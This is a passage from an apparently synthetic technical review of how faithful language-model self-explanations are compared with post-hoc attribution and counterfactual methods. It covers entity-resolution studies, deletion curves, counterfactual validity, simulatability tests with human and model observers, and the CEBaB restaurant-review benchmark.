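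They compared these lists with attributions from three methods. The first is input times gradient. The second, AGrad, multiplies the last layer's attention weights by their gradients. The third, IGrad, which they introduced, estimates how much the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output. They then masked the tokens in ranked order, 20% at a time, and recorded when the answer changed.

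On film reviews, the two larger models' edits and the phrases people marked did best, and the other methods differed little. On food recalls, the quoted phrases, the human markings and IGrad did best, while Gemma's edits were among the worst. Randl and colleagues conclude that gradient and attention methods have no advantage in faithfulness.

This conclusion covers only the methods that Randl and colleagues ran. In Arras and colleagues' verb test, input times gradient did only somewhat better than chance on small Llama models. Randl and colleagues left out relevance propagation because they knew of no suitable implementation for transformers, although AttnLRP appeared the same year. They also present counterfactuals as an alternative to LIME and SHAP without testing LIME or SHAP.

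The human markings also succeeded, even though the annotators knew nothing about how the models worked. A list can therefore pass this test just by naming the words that anyone would consider relevant. Randl and colleagues suggest that this is why the self-explanations did well, since they imitate what people would say. If so, a self-explanation could pass without containing any information specific to the model.

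The words Llama changed in food recalls did well in the masking test, but only 29% of its edits were valid counterfactuals, compared with 94% on film reviews. Llama often found the right word but replaced it badly, for instance by changing "salmonella" to "e. coli", which is also a biological hazard. The prompt had not specified a target class. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* cites the group's 2025 follow-up, *Mind the gap*, as further evidence that models typically produce valid edits, but notes that such work had not addressed minimality.

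### Explaining matches between database records

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* is a much larger comparison and includes recent models. It tests GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B on matching records, such as deciding whether two shops are selling the same camera. Seven of the ten datasets are public and cover products, beers and restaurants. Two contain invented books and car parts, which the models can't have seen in training. The last, FakER, is a stress test with 105 fields in each record.

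Each model gave a single reply containing its answer, a number for every feature, and an edited pair of records. A feature was either a whole field, such as the camera's model name, or a single word. The researchers tried a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. The prompts explained what the numbers should represent but not how to calculate them, because the researchers wanted to see what models would produce without a prescribed procedure.

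They compared these self-explanations with three post-hoc methods designed for matching records. All three need only the model's answers.

- Lemon adapts LIME to pairs of records and produces an attribution.
- CERTA copies values from other records and produces both an attribution and a counterfactual.
- Minun produces only counterfactuals. It inserts, removes and replaces words to turn one record gradually into the other, and looks for the shortest sequence of changes that alters the answer.

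CERTA takes the most explaining. Suppose the first record is a Nikon D850 with a full-frame sensor, the second is a Nikon D750, and the model says they don't match. CERTA looks for a third record that the model does match with the second, such as another listing for the D750. It then copies fields from this third record into the first and checks whether the answer changes to "match". It repeats this with many such records. With two fields, the results might be:

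| Fields copied | Times tried | Times the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | 10 | 8 |
| Sensor | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The answer changed 20 times, and the model name was among the copied fields in 18 of those cases. This share, 0.9, is the probability of necessity, which CERTA uses as the field's attribution. The sensor's attribution is 12/20, or 0.6. For the counterfactual, CERTA uses the probability of sufficiency, which is how often copying a given set of fields changed the answer. That is 0.8 for the model name alone, 0.2 for the sensor alone and 1 for both.

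### Letting the self-explanation narrow the search

The researchers also propose a hybrid method, Ellmer, that uses self-explanations to save computation. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to explain itself with each of the three prompts, and collect the top k features from each explanation.
2. Keep the k features that appear most often.
3. If the scores the model gave them add up to less than 0.5, increase k and select again.
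4. Run Lemon, CERTA or Minun, but let it change only the selected features.

For single words, k starts at 5, which leaves only 31 possible combinations to change. The average record in one of the product datasets has 59 words, which would give too many combinations to test. For fields, k starts at half of all the fields, a much looser restriction.

Ellmer can't find a cause that the model's self-explanations never mention. If a model relied on the order of the two records but always named the product title, Ellmer would search the title and might still find an edit that changes the prediction. Its results therefore depend on the self-explanations being good enough to produce a shortlist, but not on their ranking being right.

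### Deletion curves

To test the attributions, the researchers removed the highest-ranked 10% of features from every pair, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the model's F1 score each time. F1 combines the share of true matches the model finds with the share of its claimed matches that are correct. As with other deletion curves, a smaller area under the F1 curve is better. The table gives the average area over the ten datasets.

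| Model and feature | Self-explanation, plain prompt | Self-explanation, with examples | Lemon | CERTA | Ellmer with CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fields | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5, words | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fields | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, words | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fields | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
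| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Both post-hoc methods, Lemon and CERTA, beat every kind of self-explanation for all three models. The researchers report that each difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Worked examples helped, but the area for self-explanations was still about twice Lemon's and at least four times CERTA's.

The FakER dataset accounts for some of the gap. There, GPT-5's self-explanation of the fields had an area of 0.66 even with examples, compared with 0.35 for Lemon. Without FakER, the averages are 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.05 for Lemon, so on ordinary records GPT-5's ranking of fields came fairly close to Lemon's. Claude's gap hardly shrinks without FakER, with averages for words of 0.13 for the self-explanation and 0.05 for Lemon.

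The detailed post-hoc results also contain repeated numbers. All 40 values for GPT-5 with words (four methods on ten datasets) are identical to those for Claude with fields, and Llama's 40 values are the same for fields and words. At least some of these must be copying errors, since different experiments would not agree to two decimals every time. The main finding doesn't depend on the repeated numbers, because the two rows whose post-hoc values appear in no other row, GPT-5 with fields and Claude with words, show the same pattern. Small differences between models or between fields and words do depend on them.

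F1 also treats matches and non-matches unequally. It falls to 0 once the model answers "no match" for every pair. A pair that the model correctly labelled "no match" from the start affects the score only if removing features changes the answer to "match". The areas therefore mostly measure how well a method explains matches.

For the same reason, one of the study's more striking findings is doubtful. With the plain prompt, Claude's areas were 0.47 worse on pairs it had classified wrongly than on those it had classified correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that models may be rationalising their answers afterwards. But suppose Claude wrongly says that two listings don't match, and removing its top-ranked words changes its answer to a match. The explanation was good, because those words caused the mistake. If F1 compares the answers with the truth, as the description implies, correcting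 the mistake raises F1 and makes the area worse, so the measure can penalise a good explanation of a wrong answer.

### Validity, and what CERTA's perfect score means

The next table gives the validity of the edited pairs.

| Model and feature | Self-explanation, plain prompt | Self-explanation, with examples | Minun | Ellmer with Minun | CERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, words | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
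| Claude Sonnet 4.6, words | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, words | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fields | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The table leaves out the fields for GPT-5 and Llama because the two models' published self-explanation results are identical for every dataset and prompt. The text gives a range of 0.63 to 0.81 for fields, while the averages in the chart run from 0.71 to 0.83.

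CERTA's validity of 1.00 follows from its design. It copies values from a third record into the first until the model's prediction changes. Copying every field would make the first record identical to the third, which the model has already shown to produce the other prediction. Once CERTA has found a suitable third record, the search can therefore hardly fail, as long as the model's predictions are consistent. Minun also searches until the prediction changes but doesn't always succeed, so its scores are more informative.

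The model had only one attempt at each self-explanation. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.78, at least one of two would work 95% of the time, and at least one of three 99% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails on a pair once will probably fail on it again. But the researchers already had three self-generated counterfactuals for most pairs, one from each prompt. Counting how often at least one of them worked would have shown how much of CERTA's lead comes from extra tries.

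The study also doesn't report edit distance, so a counterfactual that rewrites the whole record counts as much as one that changes a single word. CERTA's rule could favour large edits, because in the example, copying both fields has a higher probability of sufficiency than copying the model name alone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-5 made the larger edits. The fields it changed in its counterfactuals accounted for 72–78% of the total in its own attributions, but only 32–37% of the changed fields were among its top-ranked ones. This would be expected if it changed many fields, both important and unimportant. For CERTA with the same model, the changed fields accounted for 49% of the total, and 76% of them were top-ranked, which suggests smaller edits that focused more on important fields. Publishing the edit distances would show which edits were larger.

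### Cost and stability

The researchers counted the tokens the model processed under each method. Self-explanations used by far the fewest and post-hoc methods the most. According to the results section, Ellmer needed 10 to 100 times fewer tokens than the post-hoc methods, but the figure in the abstract is up to 10 times fewer, so the exact reduction is unclear. Ellmer's explanations were nearly as good, with areas at most 0.02 worse than CERTA's on average. The models' own explanations thus seem useful for deciding where to search, even when their rankings are poor.

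The five researchers also belong to the team that built CERTA, and they proposed Ellmer themselves, so they had an interest in post-hoc methods doing well. This is less of a concern because Lemon and Minun, which come from other groups, also beat the self-explanations.

The self-explanations also changed with the prompt. Kendall's correlation between the rankings from different prompts, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.61 to 0.66 for GPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a model that reasons step by step can rely on different evidence from one that answers immediately. But Claude's three explanations had deletion curves of similar quality despite ranking the fields quite differently, so a user has no obvious reason to prefer one of them.

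In another check, each model's ranking of fields was almost unrelated to the average scores of the words in them. Averaging may exaggerate the mismatch. If "D850" scores 0.8 and "Nikon" scores 0, a field containing both averages 0.4 and can rank below a less important field whose only word scores 0.5. CERTA's rankings agreed only modestly with the word averages, though more consistently than the models' rankings did.

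### Why the studies disagree

Huang et al. and Randl et al. found no advantage for attribution methods, while the entity-resolution study found a large one. MExGen also clearly beat self-explanation in most of its tests on summaries. The studies differ in several ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the conflicting results, but we can identify some likely causes.

The task is probably one factor in how attribution methods compare with models' own explanations. In a film review, the words that people would mark, the words a model would name and the words that affect its answer are often the same, so a self-explanation can do well without any knowledge of the model. When the task is to decide whether two records match, the importance of a word depends on the other record. "Nikon" is decisive if the other camera is a Canon but irrelevant if it is also a Nikon. General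 knowledge about which words matter helps less in this task, and a method that runs the model on changed records has a clearer advantage.

Comparing the three studies also partly means comparing strong and weak baselines. Randl and colleagues used quick gradient and attention methods that may be weak on the models in question. CERTA and Minun are searches designed for matching records, and they test many changed versions of each pair before giving an explanation. Huang and colleagues used LIME and occlusion, but had to compute them from ChatGPT's rounded confidences.

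The measures also test different things. Masking words tests whether an explanation finds the right place in the text, and Llama's edits of food recalls did well on this measure. Most of the same edits failed on validity, which also requires a suitable replacement. Being able to check and correct edits therefore helps the post-hoc methods more in tests of validity than in tests of word lists.

Finally, the earlier studies used older or smaller models, and Kalyvas and colleagues found that size can matter a lot. But better models alone don't explain the pattern, since the study in which self-explanation did most clearly worse than attribution used the newest models. With worked examples, the average area was about 0.06 better for GPT-5's self-explanations than for Llama 3.1 8B's. Using Lemon instead of GPT-5's own explanations improved it by a further 0.07.

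## Whether explanations help predict a model's other answers

People often want an explanation so that they can anticipate what a model will do with an input they haven't tried. Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps with this. An observer, either a person or another language model, sees an input and the model's answer to it, and predicts the model's answer to a changed input. The observer does this first without the explanation and then with it:

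gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An attribution, an edited input and a paragraph of reasoning can all take this test, as long as the observer can read them.

Suppose the observer knows that the four-word classifier called the full review positive, and must predict its answers to the 15 reviews that deleting words can produce. The classifier calls eleven of these reviews positive and four negative. The table shows the observer's accuracy after drawing the most natural conclusion from each explanation. The last column gives the two answers equal weight, as if half of the test reviews were negative.

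| Explanation | The observer predicts "positive" | All 15 reviews | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | always | 73% | 50% |
| Occlusion values | always | 73% | 50% |
| "Because of the word 'superb'" | if "superb" remains | 73% | 82% |
| Shapley values and their constant | if the remaining values add up to more than 0 | 73% | 82% |
| The counterfactual "slow film" | unless both words of praise are gone | 100% | 100% |

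The self-explanation about "superb" does not improve predictions on the full set, but it improves them by 32 points on the balanced set. The result therefore depends on both the explanation and the new inputs the researcher chooses.

A deletion test fixes in advance which words to remove and what should happen to the score. In a simulation test, the new input can be any rewording, and the observer uses the explanation to predict the model's answer. This can reveal explanations that mislead readers or that readers can't use. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a printout of the model's weights as an extreme example of an unusable explanation. The weights determine every answer, but nobody could predict one by reading them. A small gain in the observer's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because the observer may have been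 unable to use it.

### Tests with people

The first careful measurements come from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, who collected 2,166 predictions from students with some training in computer science or statistics. In one test, the students studied explained examples and then predicted the model's answers to other inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its answer and explanation, and predicted the answer to an edited version. The design met four conditions that earlier studies had not combined:

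- The test inputs differed from the explained ones, because an explanation can give away the answer. LIME, for instance, displays a predicted probability.
- The students first made the same predictions without explanations.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so knowing the correct answer didn't help.
- The students had to predict every time, so a method couldn't score well by covering only a few easy inputs.

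They compared LIME with three other methods. Anchor lists words or values that nearly always lead to the same answer. Decision Boundary shows a counterfactual explanation one edit at a time. Prototype is a separate classifier that compares each input with typical examples. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last covers only the test with edited inputs.

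| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Edited inputs, both data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |

LIME's gain on income records is the only clear effect in the first two columns. The 10.3-point difference between LIME's gains on tables and text has a standard error of about 6.6, so it could be chance and doesn't establish that LIME helps only with tables. The gain on tables is also weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.014 would be from a single test, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods (the fifth combined the other four) on two data sets. If none of the methods helped, ten tests would produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time. The results for LIME and the counterfactual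 explanation are too close to show which helps more.

One of their examples shows how LIME can fail on text. The model called a review positive, and LIME gave each of its five listed words a weight below 0.04. Replacing three of those words, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the answer to negative. A reader would have had no reason to expect that from the small weights. The students' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict whether they would answer correctly, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about relying on human ratings.

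Chen and colleagues extended the test to explanations that models write in ordinary language. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. A second language model wrote further questions for each explanation, and human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the explaining model's actual answers. Generality measures how varied the questions with implied answers are, as 1 minus their average similarity.

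GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than a justification written afterwards, and precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanation. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. But the annotators never predicted answers without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the 80%. That figure also excludes questions that the explanation didn't imply an answer to, which were over 40% of those written for the yes-or-no task.

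### Attributions against self-explanations

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) applies the same simulation test to attributions and self-explanations. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0. Both questions in a pair are about the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions have no answer in the passage. A small open model answered the first question, and GPT-5-mini, the observer, predicted the small model's answer to the second.

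Hong and Roth used MExGen to compute the attributions, then put the highest-ranked sentence, word or both into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the sentence and word as fluent prose. The self-explanations were either a justification written after the answer or reasoning written before it. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to exact match, the share of predictions identical to the model's answer.

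| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Sentence attributions clearly helped more than the justifications in predicting the model's other answers, but less than the reasoning. Length doesn't explain the reasoning's advantage, since it averaged 31 to 36 words and the sentence attributions averaged 36 to 37. Single words didn't help, which matters because most attribution baselines for text score words or tokens.

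Adding one word to the top sentence roughly halved the gain for Llama, which is odd because the observer still had the whole sentence. The wording of the template may therefore affect the result as much as the attribution does. The rewritten version may have failed simply because it left out information. In one example, the original sentence gave the dates of both an invention and its patent, and the rewritten version kept only the patent.

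### Information about the task or about the model

Hong and Roth define the test as including the passage, but their prompts gave the observer only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. The observer therefore often has to guess facts that the model could read in the passage. An explanation that quotes the passage can raise the observer's accuracy by supplying those facts, even if it reveals nothing about how the model works.

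They partly controlled for this by showing the observer a random sentence from the passage instead. For Llama, this raised exact match by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. MExGen therefore selects more useful sentences, but they may be useful because they answer both questions. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble answerable ones, so two questions about a passage can easily concern the same sentence. Showing the observer the full passage in both phases would have shown whether this explains the improvement.

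Hong and Roth ran a transfer test in which the observer received one model's reasoning and predicted another model's answers. If the gain from reasoning came entirely from information about the model that wrote it, the reasoning should not have helped predict another model's answers.

| Model to predict | With its own reasoning | With another model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 19.0 (Mistral), 22.8 (Qwen) |
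| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 16.3 (Llama), 17.4 (Qwen) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22.3 | 20.1 (Llama), 21.8 (Mistral) |

On average, a model's own reasoning added 21.5 points and another model's added 19.6, so only about 2 points, or a tenth of the gain, were specific to the model being explained. The shared part may still be a correct explanation, because the three models may answer for similar reasons. But a researcher who reported only the 24 points for Llama would greatly overstate how much its reasoning reveals about Llama in particular. The same control would be useful for attributions, since a sentence that affects one model's answer probably affects other models' answers too.

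Hong and Roth also trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate each model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material. At test time the student saw the passage and the new question but no explanation. Training on sentence attributions changed exact match by between −1.0 and 0.2 points, while training on reasoning raised it by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. The attribution gain disappeared, as we would expect if the sentences had mainly made up for the missing passage, but this isn't conclusive because learning from explanations in training differs from reading one before making a prediction.

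### Whether a language model can stand in for a person

Using a language model as the observer makes large tests practical. Hong and Roth's counts of improved and worsened predictions give a 95% interval of about ±3 points for Llama's sentence attributions, compared with ±9 for LIME in the student tests. It is unclear whether the more precise figure would also hold for human readers.

There is some evidence that a language model could replace human annotators in judging what an explanation implies about a model's other answers. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other (0.486 against 0.504), but GPT-3 did not (0.339). However, the annotators had strict instructions to judge what an explanation logically implied, which is a narrower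 task than guessing what a model will do.

An earlier study by the same pair, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), is less encouraging. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that changed an earlier question in one of seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some". Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% when they saw GPT-4's explanations. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a simple standard error for that difference is 2.6 points, so the true effect could be zero. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

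Language-model observers seemed to benefit far more than the volunteers. Across explanations from three models, the average gain was about 31 points for GPT-3.5 as observer and 15 for GPT-4.1. But the observers could reply that they couldn't guess, which counted as wrong, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one condition, GPT-4's reasoning raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 48.8% to 69.3%. Over the same two phases, the share of questions GPT-4.1 answered rose from 59.1% to 79.9%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 82.6% to 86.8%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, the gain would have been about 10 points instead of 20.5. Hase and Bansal's fourth condition is meant to prevent this kind of inflation.

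The language-model observer and the volunteers made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, while two random guessers would agree half the time. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gain from Llama's sentence attributions fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from its reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. The finding that reasoning helps more than attributions therefore seems fairly secure, but the size of the gain from attributions seems uncertain.

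*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports smaller gains from self-explanations, between 3.8 and 10.8 points. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the observers' wrong predictions. The conclusion held across different groups of observers, but all of them were models, so the objection about people remains. A sensible compromise is to use a language model for the full test and people for a sample of the same items, and to require both to guess on every item.

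### Real edits to restaurant reviews

Another approach removes the observer altogether. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping the rest the same. "Excellent lobster" might become "terrible lobster", for example. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Running a model on a review before and after an edit gives the true effect of the change, and an explanation method has to predict that effect:

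error = average distance between f(x′) − f(x) and the predicted change

Here x is the original review, x′ is the edited one, and f gives the model's probabilities for one to five stars. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare the direction of the change, its size, or both.

Most of the explanation methods tested on a BERT classifier did worse than a simple baseline. To predict how the model's output would change if a review called the food bad, the baseline finds another real review that does so and has otherwise similar opinions, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two. The comparison favours the baseline somewhat, because it uses information about which change the editor made and predicted labels for all four aspects. Several of the other methods, including a version of Shapley values for concepts, used neither. Still, a researcher who has such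 labels should run this baseline, since a more complicated explanation that predicts less well is of little use.

Later work has used CEBaB's edits to train explanation methods as well as test them, as in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022). *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) used CEBaB to evaluate explanation methods that either use edits written by a language model or match similar reviews.

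CEBaB's original comparison covers methods that explain a model's output in terms of concepts such as food quality, not word attributions such as LIME. A researcher could test a self-explanation the same way by asking the model how its rating would change if the food had been bad. Testing a word attribution would first require a rule for turning its values into a prediction, and values computed by deleting words don't cover the words that the editor added.
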